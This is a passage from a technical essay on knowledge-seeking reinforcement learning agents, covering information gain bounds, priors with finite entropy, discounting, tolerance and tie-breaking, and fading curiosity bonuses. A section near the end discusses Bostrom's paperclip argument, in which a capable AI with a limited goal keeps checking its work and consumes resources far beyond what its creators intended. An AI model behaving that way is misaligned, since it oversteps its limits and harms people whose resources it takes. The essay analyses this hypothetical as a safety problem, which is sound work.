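The sum of $1/n$ over all $n$ is infinite, so the entropy is too. The entropy diverges slowly, and only because of very unlikely environments. Baccetti and Visser show that the possibilities with probability at least $p$ contribute at most $\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$ bits in total, so the environments with weights of $2^{-100}$ or more account for at most 100 bits.

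Infinite entropy is a problem here because the agent can collect the information, unlike that of the coin behind a locked door. A policy's value is a weighted sum of nonnegative divergences, so it is at least as large as the contribution from the string-showing environments. In each of these environments, the divergence is the surprise that the mixture assigns to the endless sequence shown. By Gibbs' inequality, which Baccetti and Visser derive from elementary calculus, average surprise is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual weights, and it then equals the entropy. The contribution from these environments is therefore infinite. Since they ignore actions, it is infinite for every policy, and an agent that adds up its gains over an endless future cannot rank one policy above another. The remaining information stays infinite however much the agent has seen, because for any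 string, some environment would have produced the same observations so far and will show that string next.

Even without a finite bound on total gain, the expected gain from a single step still tends to zero with probability one if the number of possible observations is finite. The limit on prediction error, $\log_2 \frac{1}{w(\mu)}$, does not depend on the prior's entropy, so whichever candidate is true, the mixture's predictions approach that candidate's own. The expected gain from an observation is the average difference between the entropy of the mixture's prediction and the entropy of the true candidate's prediction. That difference cannot exceed the largest possible entropy of an observation, and it vanishes in the long run, so its average vanishes too. An agent with the universal prior therefore slows down, but there is no limit set in advance on how much it will learn or how many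 informative steps it should expect.

### Two repairs, and what they are facts about

In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike gives two ways to make the infinite-horizon value converge. The first is discounting, where a gain at step $t$ counts with weight $\gamma_t$. If the weights have a finite sum, the discounted total cannot exceed that sum times the most information one observation can provide. For a lamp that is either lit or dark, with weights of 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on, the bound is 100 bits. The second is a prior with finite entropy, which Leike credits to Lattimore. Leike and Hutter avoid needing either method by giving their knowledge-seeking agents a finite lifetime.

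Cohen and colleagues take the second way and change the prior to

$$w(\nu) = \frac{2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}}{\mathcal{N}}, \qquad \varepsilon > 0,$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ makes the weights sum to one. The change works because of a general fact that Baccetti and Visser prove: raising any set of probabilities to a power above one and rescaling gives a distribution with finite entropy. In this case the reason is easy to see. The troublesome terms $K\,2^{-K}$ turn into $2^{-K} \cdot K\,2^{-\varepsilon K}$. The second factor never exceeds $0.53/\varepsilon$, and the first factors sum to at most one, so the entropy is at most $0.53\,(1+\varepsilon)/(\varepsilon\mathcal{N})$ bits.

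The new prior weakens the guarantee on prediction only slightly. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and ignoring the rescaling, the weight of an environment with a 100-bit program drops from $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-101}$, and the limit on prediction error in that environment rises from 100 bits to 101. The new prior loses the property that makes the old one universal, because its weights fall below those of $2^{-K}$ by a factor that grows without limit as programs get longer. But every computable environment still has a positive weight, and most of the convergence theory requires only that.

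Cohen and colleagues require only that $\varepsilon$ be positive, because finite entropy "facilitates analysis". The companion paper *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) likewise calls the entropies of its agent's beliefs "finite by design" and uses their finiteness to prove that exploration dies away. The entropy grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks toward zero, so a designer can set the total the agent expects to learn to almost any large value. The designer cannot calculate that total exactly, since no program computes $K$.

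Discounting and a steeper prior both make the sum converge, but only the prior changes how much the agent expects to learn. Discounting changes what the agent wants. Its beliefs stay the same and an infinite amount remains for it to find out, but it gives the distant part of that amount almost no weight. The steeper prior is part of the agent, so an agent built with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ really does expect a finite total, plans accordingly, and would be incoherent if it expected more. That total does not measure how much there is to know about the world. Two agents with different values of $\varepsilon$ could live through the same history, with the same evidence, and disagree about whether they had nearly finished learning. A claim that such an agent has collected 99% of its attainable information is therefore largely a claim about $\varepsilon$. The slowing of its learning is a more robust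 result, because it also happens under the original prior.

### A coin of unknown bias

Attainable information can be infinite even without a prior over all programs. A single coin is enough if its probability of heads, $\theta$, can be any number between 0 and 1.

The candidates no longer form a list, and none has a positive weight of its own, so the entropy formula does not apply. Its usual replacement for continuous quantities, differential entropy, can be negative, as *Differential Shannon and Rényi entropies revisited* (2025) notes. The proof of the bound required the final entropy to be nonnegative. That step fails here because the differential entropy of the agent's beliefs about $\theta$ falls toward minus infinity as those beliefs become more concentrated. Information gain can still be defined, and *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) defines it for continuous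 unknowns through the same mutual information as for a list of candidates.

For a uniform prior on $\theta$ one can work the gain out by hand. The order of the tosses carries no information about $\theta$, so the number of heads in $n$ tosses is all that matters. The gain is the entropy of that number as the agent predicts it, minus the entropy it would have if $\theta$ were known. Under a uniform prior every count from 0 to $n$ is equally likely, so the first entropy is $\log_2(n+1)$. With $\theta$ known, the count has a bell-shaped distribution with variance $n\theta(1-\theta)$, whose entropy is about $\frac{1}{2}\log_2\big(2\pi e\, n\theta(1-\theta)\big)$. The average of $\log_2 \theta(1-\theta)$ over the uniform prior is $-2/\ln 2$, or about $-2.89$. Putting these together gives

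$$\text{gain after } n \text{ tosses} \approx \log_2 n - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n - 2.05 + 1.44 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n - 0.60 \text{ bits}.$$

The exact values are slightly higher for small $n$:

| Tosses seen | Expected total gain (bits) | Expected gain from the next toss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.279 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 2.74 | 0.0070 |
| 1,000 | 4.38 | 0.00072 |
| 10,000 | 6.04 | 0.000072 |
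| 1,000,000 | 9.36 | 0.00000072 |

After the first few tosses, the $n$th toss yields about $0.72/n$ bits. The total has no upper limit, but the agent has to quadruple the number of tosses it has seen to gain each additional bit. An agent that has watched 10,000 tosses needs another 30,000 for its next bit.

The factor of one half arises because, after $n$ tosses, the agent knows $\theta$ to within a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The number of biases it can tell apart therefore grows as $\sqrt{n}$, and the information is roughly the logarithm of that number, which grows as $\frac{1}{2}\log n$. *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (2017) uses the same idea to look for the prior under which an agent would learn the most from the data. For a single toss, that prior gives half its weight to a coin that always lands heads and half to one that always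 lands tails. The toss then yields exactly 1 bit, compared with 0.28 bits under the uniform prior.

Real agents store numbers to finite precision, which makes their candidates countable again, but this may change little. An agent that considers only the 1,001 biases 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1 has a prior entropy of 9.97 bits. Neighboring biases near one half are hard to tell apart with fewer than about a million tosses. Until then, the agent's learning follows the table closely, and afterward it levels off. If the coin will be tossed only 10,000 times, the agent can expect to gain about 6 bits, so the 9.97-bit bound does not limit its learning.

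The gains shrink in this example because of noise. Suppose instead that a screen shows the binary digits of an unknown number between 0 and 1, one per step, and that the prior on the number is uniform. Each digit then yields a full bit, no matter how many came before it. This cannot happen with a countable list of candidates that all have positive weight, because the total prediction error is finite whichever candidate is true, even if the entropy of the prior is infinite.

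### Several unknowns, and unknown functions

A coin has one unknown parameter. With $d$ parameters and $n$ independent observations, the expected total gain grows as

$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2 n + \text{constant},$$

provided the model is smooth and the data can identify every parameter. Clarke and Barron proved the law for Bayesian learners, and Rissanen had arrived at the same leading term from data compression, as the number of bits it costs to describe $d$ fitted parameters. *Generalized mutual information and their reference priors under Csizar f-divergence* (2023) sketches the reasoning. Near the true parameters the logarithm of the likelihood looks like an upside-down bowl, which becomes narrower in each of the $d$ directions in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The mixture's probability for the data is the volume under the corresponding peak, so relative to the probability that the true parameters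 give, it shrinks as $n^{-d/2}$. The gain is the average logarithm of the true probability divided by the mixture's, hence $\frac{d}{2}\log_2 n$. With ten parameters, quadrupling the data brings 10 bits instead of 1, and each observation brings about $7.2/n$ bits. The decline has the same shape as for the coin and starts from a higher level.

Sometimes the unknown is a whole function, such as the rule that takes a robot's current state and motor command to its next state. A common tool for this is the Gaussian process, a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. It supplies a prediction at every point along with a variance that measures how unsure the model is. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, built an exploring agent on models that report their uncertainty in this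 way. They show that the information gained along a trajectory is at most a sum with one term for each step and each coordinate of the state:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\Big(1 + \frac{\text{model variance}}{\text{noise variance}}\Big).$$

The term is half a bit when the model's variance equals the noise variance, and 0.007 bits when the model's variance is a hundredth of the noise variance. In the simplest case, the agent repeatedly measures the same fixed number, starting with a variance equal to that of the noise. The terms then add up to exactly $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(n+1)$ bits after $n$ measurements, which is again the law for one parameter.

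A function has no fixed number of parameters, so the total information gain can grow faster than that, depending on how smooth the function is under the prior. Sukhija and colleagues measure the difficulty by the largest sum of model variances an agent could encounter over $N$ episodes. If this sum grows more slowly than $N$, the model's uncertainty goes to zero and the agent converges on the true dynamics. The guarantee applies to the average episode and doesn't cap the total, so such an agent may have an unlimited amount to learn and still learn less and less each day.

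### Learning by calculation

So far the agent has had unlimited computing power, which affects what counts as learning. An ideal Bayesian agent that knows the rules of chess has nothing left to learn about the game, because its beliefs already include every consequence of the rules, whereas a real player who knows the rules still has nearly everything to learn. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its data came from a short set of rules and a short learning algorithm, so by the usual measures of information it learned next to nothing. Finzi and colleagues regard that conclusion as plainly wrong.

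They propose measures that depend on the learner's computing budget. Of all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within the time allowed, take the program $P$ that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\Big],$$

the length of the program plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. They call the second part the time-bounded entropy, which is what looks random to a learner with this budget. The first part is the "epiplexity", the structure that such a learner can extract.

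Pseudorandom numbers show how far time-bounded entropy can depart from ordinary entropy. A generator stretches a secret seed of, say, 128 random bits into a million bits of output, whose entropy is still 128 bits. An ideal agent would work out the seed from not much more than the first 128 bits it saw, predict the rest and have nothing more to learn, so its late life would begin almost at once. For an agent limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is close to the full length of the output and the epiplexity is close to a constant. Such an agent finds the millionth bit as surprising as the first and never extracts anything useful. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

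The error can also run the other way, because a limited agent may keep learning long after the ideal one would have stopped. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple fixed rule, an ideal agent that knew the rule and the starting grid would have no uncertainty left. A limited observer lacks the computing power to simulate a large grid cell by cell. It does better by discovering the moving shapes that the rule produces and learning how they behave, which the rule itself does not state. Finzi and colleagues also prove, again on a cryptographic assumption, that some data sources have epiplexity that grows at least logarithmically with the amount of data. There is therefore no fixed limit, across all sources, on how much structure a limited learner can find, though the proof guarantees only very slow growth.

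Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed a goal for curious agents that rewards calculation. In his theory of compression progress, the agent keeps its whole history in compressed form, and its reward is the number of bits it saves when it finds a better way to compress the same history. Suppose an agent has recorded a million decimal digits of $\pi$ without recognizing them. Stored as arbitrary digits, they take about 3.3 million bits. When the agent finds a short program that prints them, it saves nearly all of those bits, but its information gain is zero because it has observed nothing new. An ideal Bayesian agent would have recognized the pattern early on, after no more bits of surprise than it takes to write the program down. The savings on a fixed record cannot exceed the record's length, but records keep growing, so compression progress has no lifetime limit comparable to the prior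 entropy.

Limited memory also breaks the bound, because the proof assumes that each step starts with the uncertainty left by the last one. An agent that forgets the secret number every night starts each morning with 3 bits of uncertainty and can gain 3 bits of information again, so its total can grow by 3 bits every day it lives.

### When the truth is not among the candidates

The bound holds for the agent's own expectations whatever the world is like, but it may not hold for what actually happens if the true environment is missing from the agent's list. Cohen and colleagues call the true environment's inclusion "a very unassuming assumption" when the list contains every computable environment. That is reasonable, but no machine can hold that list, and a world containing another agent of this ideal kind would generally not be on it, because such agents are not computable.

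Suppose the coin that the agent believes favors either heads or tails by 80 to 20 is in fact fair. The agent's beliefs depend only on the lead of heads over tails, which keeps returning to zero however long the tossing continues. At each return, the agent is back at even odds and expects to gain 0.28 bits from the next toss. Between returns, it becomes almost certain of one false candidate and later of the other, without ever settling on either. Over 10,000 tosses, its expected gains total about 65 bits on average, although its initial uncertainty was only 1 bit, and the total keeps growing in proportion to the square root of the number of tosses.

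A coin that lands heads 60% of the time leads to a failure that is harder to notice. The odds now drift toward the candidate that favors heads, by 0.4 bits per toss on average. The agent soon becomes certain that the coin lands heads 80% of the time, its expected information gain goes to zero, and later tosses don't change its mind. Its predictions continue indefinitely to lose about 0.15 bits per toss compared with predictions that use the true probability. Measured by remaining information, this agent is in late life, just like one that has found the truth. The two can be told apart only by comparing how well each predicts with how well it expected to predict, and a knowledge-seeking agent has no candidate that would lead it to make that comparison.

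### Which agents have a late life

An agent reaches late life only if the information it can attain is finite and it eventually collects most of it. An agent with a finite-entropy prior does so if it has perfect memory, enough computing power to apply Bayes' rule, enough time, and access to most of what it could have learned. Late life implies good prediction only if the true environment is among the agent's candidates. An agent with an infinite-entropy prior can also reach late life if its observations can reveal only a finite amount of information. For example, an agent that is infinitely uncertain about a number but can observe only its sign has at most 1 bit to collect.

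With the universal prior or a coin of unknown bias, an agent that values all of its endless future equally has no late life in this sense, because it always has an infinite amount of information left to gain. Discounting produces something similar to a late life, because the discounted value of the remaining information can fall close to zero. An agent that discounts by 1% per toss values the future of the unknown coin at more than 2 bits at the start and about 0.007 bits after 10,000 tosses.

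A finite lifetime makes the attainable information finite too, but the deadline then determines when late life begins. If the unknown coin will be tossed $T$ times in all, about $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{1}{f}$ bits remain after a fraction $f$ of the tosses. Halfway through, half a bit remains, whether $T$ is a thousand or a million. That is 11% of the attainable information in the shorter life and 5% in the longer one. Extending the agent's lifetime to four times its original length adds another bit to learn, so someone who can grant the extension can take the agent out of late life at any point. An agent with finite prior entropy that has already planned over an endless future gains nothing from an extension.

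## Whether the agent loses interest as less remains to be learned

An agent that started with 1,000 bits to collect and has gathered 99% of them has 10 bits left for the rest of its endless life. The value of its best policy has fallen by a factor of 100 and should keep falling toward zero. If value measures how much the agent wants something, an agent whose best option is worth a billionth of a bit should want hardly anything. It therefore seems natural to conclude that the agent will gradually lose interest, as people do when they have nearly exhausted a subject. The curiosity bonuses in practical learning systems also fade with familiarity.

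The last step of this argument is wrong. Value ranks the agent's options, and a ranking has no strength.

### A smaller prize leaves the ranking alone

Suppose that late in life every policy's value is $c$ times what it once was, for some tiny positive $c$. Then

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\, c\,V^{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi},$$

so the agent does exactly what it would have done before. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, point out the same thing about reward: multiplying all rewards by a constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. (The multiplier has to be positive, since a negative one would turn the ranking upside down.)

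In this example, the coin favors either heads or tails by 80 to 20, and the agent chooses at each step between tossing it and waiting. The lead in the table is the difference between the numbers of heads and tails so far.

| Lead | Weight on the less likely candidate | Expected gain from the next toss (bits) | Remaining information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.11 |
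| 6 | 0.00024 | 0.00029 | 0.0033 |
| 15 | 0.0000000009 | 0.000000001 | 0.00000003 |

At a lead of 15, a toss offers a billionth of a bit of information and waiting offers none, so an exact maximizer tosses. An agent with a long enough horizon would even walk a thousand steps to the coin if nothing nearer could teach it anything. We would call a person who did this obsessive because they would be giving up other things they care about. A knowledge-seeking agent has nothing else to give up, so the walk isn't evidence of a strong desire to learn.

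In practice, the information offered by different options does not shrink by the same factor. A coin of unknown bias that the agent has tossed 10,000 times still offers about 0.00007 bits per toss. That is about 60,000 times as much as the 80-to-20 coin offers at a lead of 15, although the 80-to-20 coin may have been the better choice at the start. Age therefore changes which questions the agent works on without making it work less.

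Only a limited number of steps can yield more than 0.1 bits, but this limit does not make the agent stop after the last one.

### Ties, tolerance and cost

An exact maximizer is indifferent only between options of exactly equal value. Such ties occur when nothing remains to be learned, but they can also occur before the agent has learned anything. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring once or never. On its first step, the agent can either inspect the machine, which shows whether the alarm will ever ring, or play with the machine's display and permanently lose the chance to inspect. The agent assigns probability one half to the alarm never ringing. If the alarm does ring, each further step of delay is half as likely as the one before. The prior entropy is 2 bits.

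An agent that inspects will collect all 2 bits, counting what it learns later about the timing. An agent that plays will also collect them all if it listens forever. It knows everything once the alarm rings, and if the alarm stays silent, the probability that it will still ring falls to 1 in 1,025 after ten checks and keeps falling toward zero. An agent that adds up its gains over an endless future therefore has no preference between inspecting and playing on the first step of its life. Any finite horizon or any discounting breaks the tie in favor of inspecting. The tie also requires infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that, with a finite list of environments that each have positive weight, a policy that acquires strictly better evidence always has a strictly higher total information gain.

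Tolerance is a more common source of indifference. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its value is always within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. No policy is worth less than zero or more than the remaining information, so once the remaining information falls below $\varepsilon$, every policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal. With a tolerance of 0.01 bits, the agent in the table may do anything at a lead of six, including continuing to toss. The tolerance allows the agent to be idle but gives it no reason to be, so what it does depends on details of the program that perhaps nobody has thought about.

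The gridworld planner that Aslanides and colleagues used simulates possible futures and divides its 600 simulations among the actions using a two-part score. The first part is the action's estimated value, divided by the largest total the agent could collect over its six-step horizon. The second is a bonus for actions the planner has tried less often. In the model where only a reward dispenser's location is unknown, the prior entropy is at most 6.6 bits, so the divisor is about 40. A plan worth 0.01 bits then scores 0.00025 on the first part, while the bonus for an action that has received a fifth of the simulations is about 0.33. Differences in value that small hardly affect how the planner allocates its simulations, because the designers fixed the scale at the start of the agent's life. If they rescaled by the agent's current entropy instead, the search would respond to small gains again.

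A penalty for acting gives the agent a reason to stop. Suppose each step carries a penalty equivalent to 0.01 bits, doing nothing carries none, and the prior entropy is 1,000 bits. A step's immediate expected gain offsets the penalty only if it is at least 0.01 bits. The agent can expect at most 1,000/0.01 = 100,000 such steps, because its total expected gain cannot exceed the prior entropy.

The same limit holds for an agent that plans ahead and pays for steps that teach it nothing in themselves, such as opening a cover. Let $T$ be the number of steps it pays for and $c$ the cost of each. It could have had a net value of zero by never starting, so its best policy must satisfy

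$$\text{expected total gain} - c\,\mathbb{E}[T] \ge 0, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \mathbb{E}[T] \le \frac{\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{c}.$$

When each toss carries a penalty, the bound on total information gain does make the agent lose interest abruptly. With the 80-to-20 coin and a penalty of 0.1 bits per toss, the limit is ten tosses. An agent that looked only one toss ahead would stop at a lead of two, where the next toss yields only 0.07 bits. An agent that plans further ahead tosses again at that point, because the result may restore enough uncertainty to make more tosses worthwhile. It stops at a lead of three, after 4.8 tosses on average.

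The cost makes the agent lose interest in learning because it gives the agent something other than information to care about. Scaling down all the information gains can now change which option is best, since the cost stays the same. Agents that also seek reward lose interest in learning for the same reason.

### Why approximation brings a tolerance

Ties may make an exact knowledge-seeking agent impossible to build, even in principle. In 2015 Leike and Hutter asked how closely a computer could approximate these agents when the candidate environments include every one that a program can approximate from below. The mildest kind of uncomputability is limit computability, where a program for the agent's policy repeatedly guesses the right action and eventually settles on it, but no one can tell when it has settled. At the next level up, the program can also consult an oracle that tells whether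 any given program will ever halt.

For agents with a finite lifetime, they proved that some $\varepsilon$-optimal knowledge-seeking policies are limit computable. They could place exact policies only at the next level. They list as open whether exact policies really are that hard, though they expect that the result cannot be improved.

The gap exists because a program can't always tell whether two actions have equal values. It can compute successive guesses at each action's value, and these guesses converge. If the values differ, the guesses eventually separate and the program settles on the better action, but if they are equal, the guesses may swap places forever, and the program's choice changes each time. Agreement between the guesses never proves a tie, because two values that match to a thousand decimal places may differ in the next. As Leike and Hutter observe, choosing between tied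 actions is easy, but finding out whether they are tied is hard. Allowing a tolerance removes this difficulty, because the program then needs each value only to within $\varepsilon/2$ and doesn't have to determine whether two nearly equal values are exactly equal.

Late in life, the agent is almost always comparing nearly equal actions. The tolerance that makes it computable therefore does most of its harm then, and can cause the agent to miss all the information that remains. Measured from the start of life, the loss is small, since a policy that stops seeking information when 0.001 bits remain loses at most 0.001 bits.

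Leike and Hutter show that the tolerance can shrink toward zero over time, at any computable rate, without making the agent harder to approximate. Late-life behavior then depends on whether the tolerance or the gains shrink faster. For a coin of unknown bias, the next ten tosses together offer about $7/n$ bits after the first $n$. A tolerance of $1/\sqrt{n}$ exceeds this within a few dozen tosses, and from then on the agent may ignore the coin. A tolerance of $2^{-n}$ soon falls far below the gains and stays there, so the agent has to keep tossing.

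These results cover only finite lifetimes. For infinite lifetimes with discounting, the best known results put both the approximate and the exact agents one level higher.

### An agent with nothing left to learn

The agent that Orseau and colleagues designed in 2013 learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, so it eventually knows what every button would do without pressing it. It may still be ignorant of a great deal. Viteri and colleagues note that the theorem needs assumptions about the prior and the horizon, and that it covers only what could follow from the history the agent has actually reached. If opening the left door locked the right one, for example, the agent can predict only that the right one will stay shut.

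Once the remaining information is exactly zero, all policies tie, and the designer's tie-breaking rule decides what the agent does. Aslanides and colleagues saw this in mazes where the only unknown was the location of the dispenser. After the agent found it, nothing was left to learn, and the agent wandered at random because the program broke ties at random. One of its five actions was to stand still, but it had no more reason to choose that than any other. If the program had always chosen the first action on its list, the agent would have walked in one direction until it hit a wall and then kept pushing against it.

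This state is easy to reach when observations can rule candidates out, as they could in that maze. The same design was also tested with a richer model, in which each tile had its own unknown chance of paying out. After 440 steps, it had discovered over 90% of the maze but was still gaining information about those chances by revisiting tiles.

In a noisy world, a false candidate's weight can keep shrinking without ever reaching zero, so the exact tie never comes and the ideal agent never stops. On a real computer, rounding might stop it for a reason unrelated to its goal. Standard 64-bit arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers much below $10^{-323}$. The weight of the wrong candidate for the 80-to-20 coin falls by a factor of four each time the lead grows by one, so it rounds to zero at a lead of 538, after roughly 900 tosses. Bayes' rule cannot restore a weight of zero, so the agent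 permanently loses interest in the coin.

### Removing the last doubts

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that a limited goal does not lead to limited behavior. Suppose someone tells a very capable AI to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI can never be certain that it has finished, because it may have miscounted or its memories of making the paperclips may be false. Another check would make success slightly more probable, and the AI does not care about the resources the check uses. It therefore keeps checking, and building whatever would help it check, even if its creators thought a fixed number was safer than "as many as possible" because the AI would stop when it finished.

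The argument applies scale invariance. The chance of a mistake becomes vanishingly small, but an agent with no other goal has nothing that outweighs it. This applies even more closely to a knowledge-seeking agent, because its only goal is to remove doubt. If it assigns a probability of one in a billion to the count being wrong, it can expect to gain about 0.00000003 bits by finding out. Under the universal prior, some doubt of this kind always remains.

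The knowledge-seeking agent differs from the paperclip maker in two ways. Its standard model assumes a perfect record of its own history, so concern about false memories arises only if the designer builds it in. It also values learning of an error even when it can do nothing about it, whereas the paperclip maker cares only about errors it can act on.

*Superintelligence* leaves open the problem of specifying goals that really are limited. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading-group guide to the book, lists this as a research topic. Its example is an AI that is asked for ten paperclips and should not use everything within reach to become slightly more certain that it has made them. One common proposal is satisficing, in which the agent accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. For example, an AI told to be 95% sure of having made the paperclips can stop once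 it reaches 95%.

The objection is that a satisficer may stop but doesn't have to. A plan that turns a continent into counting machines also meets the 95% threshold, and an agent that happens to think of that plan first has no reason to look for a more modest one. A tolerance $\varepsilon$ has the same weakness, because it is satisficing with the threshold set just below the maximum. A more complete reply combines the threshold with a penalty, so that the agent takes the good-enough plan with the lowest penalty. This limits effort only as far as the penalty covers everything people would mind losing.

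Satisficing does work better for a knowledge-seeker in one respect. An AI that makes paperclips can always doubt how many there are, but an ideal knowledge-seeker can calculate the entropy of its own beliefs from its history. It therefore has nothing to check when it follows a rule such as "stop when less than one bit of uncertainty is left". The designer still has to define stopping, because otherwise the agent again faces tied policies.

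### Curiosity bonuses that fade

Practical agents do lose their curiosity. In deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward, designers often add an exploration bonus $r^i$ to the task reward $r^e$, so that the agent maximizes $r^e + \beta r^i$. A simple bonus is $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state, which falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. The task reward does not shrink, so the agent turns from exploring to the task. This does not contradict scale invariance, because the bonus shrinks relative to the task reward.

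Many designers want the agent to lose interest as less remains to be learned. Caron and colleagues argue that a bonus changes the problem the agent is solving, and that a persistent bonus may pull the final policy away from the best solution of the original task. *Wonder Wins Ways* (2025), which concerns groups of learning agents, presents a bonus that shrinks as uncertainty falls and counts this as an advantage, arguing that persistent curiosity can destabilize training.

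An exploration bonus can fade long before the agent has learned what it needs. The survey *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats vanishing bonuses as a standard problem of the field. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) explains that once a state has lost its novelty, the agent has no encouragement to return to it, whatever it might learn by going on from there. An ideal knowledge-seeker would still value a familiar corridor that leads to an unexplored room, but the bonus depends only on how familiar the corridor is.

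Their solution was to clear the agent's memory of the situations it has met at the start of each episode, meaning one play of the game. The agent earns a bonus for reaching situations unlike those in this memory, so a room it has entered thousands of times counts as new again in the next episode. A second, slower measure of novelty covers the agent's whole life and can multiply the bonus by up to five but never reduce it. To keep this lasting bonus from harming the agent's play, they trained one network to follow 32 policies with different values of $\beta$, from 0.3 down to zero, and judged it by the policy with $\beta = 0$.

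In the Atari game *Pitfall!*, where rewards are very rare, the agent averaged 8,400 points, compared with −3 for a leading method based on lifelong novelty and 6,500 for a human player. It explored 46 rooms per episode on average and crossed 14 before it found its first reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, another game known for hard exploration, it scored 10,400, only slightly more than the lifelong-novelty method's 10,100. Across all 57 Atari games tested, its median score was about 1,350% of human performance, while the agent it was built on, which had no curiosity bonus, reached 1,920%.

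Permanent curiosity also hurt performance at *Pong*, where a version with a single, always-curious policy scored −9.4, while the agent without a bonus reached the maximum of 21. With 32 policies, the score recovered to 19.6. The exploring policy remained just as curious, but the designers could now switch to a policy without curiosity.

Erasing the memory gets around the limit on total learning, just as forgetting the secret number every night does. Whether this is sensible depends on the world. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that bonuses which reset every episode have driven progress in procedurally generated environments, where the computer builds a new world each time. Each new world really does renew the agent's uncertainty, and a lifelong bonus could fade while that world was still unexplored.

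Designers of newer systems still try to keep curiosity from fading. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) applies a curiosity bonus to agents that combine vision and language, and resets it during training so that it does not shrink too early. In tests on box-pushing puzzles and navigation, agents without the reset learned reasonably well at first but fell behind later. Weighting curiosity too heavily, at 0.5 in these tests, distracted the agent and made its exploration noisy. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that none of the earlier bonuses it reviews fully addresses how the balance between curiosity and task reward should change over training, and it uses evolutionary search to look for a good schedule.

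## Whether the agent hurries its learning or puts it off

An agent that still ranks learning above everything else may postpone it. A limit on total learning gives the agent no reason to hurry or to ration its learning. An agent that adds up its gains over an endless future values a bit learned now the same as a bit learned in a million steps.

### What a delay costs

Suppose the agent at the secret-number machine can either press a button or wait, and waiting changes nothing. Waiting once and then pressing the three useful buttons is worth 3 bits, the same as pressing them immediately. This is true at every later step too, so no single delay reduces the information the agent can still gain, but an agent that waits forever learns nothing.

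Whether this happens depends on the tie-breaking rule. If the program tosses a fair coin to choose between waiting and pressing a useful button, the three presses take six steps on average. If it always chooses the first tied action on its list, and that action is waiting, it never presses any button.

To see what would create urgency, let $R_\gamma(h)$ be the most the agent can still expect to collect after history $h$ when each further step multiplies the weight of a gain by $\gamma$. The cost of waiting one step is

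$$R_\gamma(h) - \big(g_{\text{wait}} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[R_\gamma(h')]\big),$$

where $g_{\text{wait}}$ is what the agent expects to learn while waiting and $h'$ is the history afterward. With $\gamma = 1$, nothing to learn from waiting and nothing lost by it, the cost is zero however large or small the remaining information is. Delay has a cost only if later gains count for less or if waiting reduces what the agent can still collect.

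Discounting makes later gains count for less. If waiting one step has no other effect, it reduces the value by $(1-\gamma)R_\gamma(h)$. This loss is positive while anything remains to be learned, so an exact maximizer doesn't wait, but an approximate one might. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and a program accepts any action whose value is within 0.01 bits of the best. Once less than 1 bit remains, each step of delay loses less than 0.01 bits, so the program may keep delaying and lose almost a whole bit in total. A tolerance of 0.01 bits on the value of the whole policy would prevent this, because it limits the combined loss from all the delays.

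### One quick bit or six slow ones

Suppose source A gives 1 bit in one step. Source B needs three steps of preparation that yield no information, then gives 6 bits on the fourth step. Both sources stay available, so the agent can collect all 7 bits in five steps in either order. Taking A first is worth $1 + 6\gamma^4$, and taking B first is worth $6\gamma^3 + \gamma^4$.

| Discount factor per step | A first (bits) | B first (bits) | Choice |
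|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.81 | A |
| 0.7 | 2.44 | 2.30 | A |
| 0.9 | 4.94 | 5.03 | B |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | Either |

Taking A first delays 6 bits by one step, while taking B first delays 1 bit by four steps. The two losses are equal when $6\gamma^3(1-\gamma) = 1-\gamma^4$. Dividing both sides by $1-\gamma$ gives

$$6\gamma^3 = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3,$$

which puts the switch at about 0.78. Above that value, the agent learns nothing for three steps because it is preparing for B. An observer who recorded only its gains might think it had no interest in learning.

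A patient agent does not always take the larger source first. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent compares the sources by bits per step, and it takes B first because B gives 6 bits for four steps of work while A gives 1 bit for one step. If B gave only 3 bits, the agent would take A first at every discount factor below 1. The rule is a simple case of the index that Gittins introduced in 1979 for choosing among slot machines. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that this index scores each machine separately from the rest.

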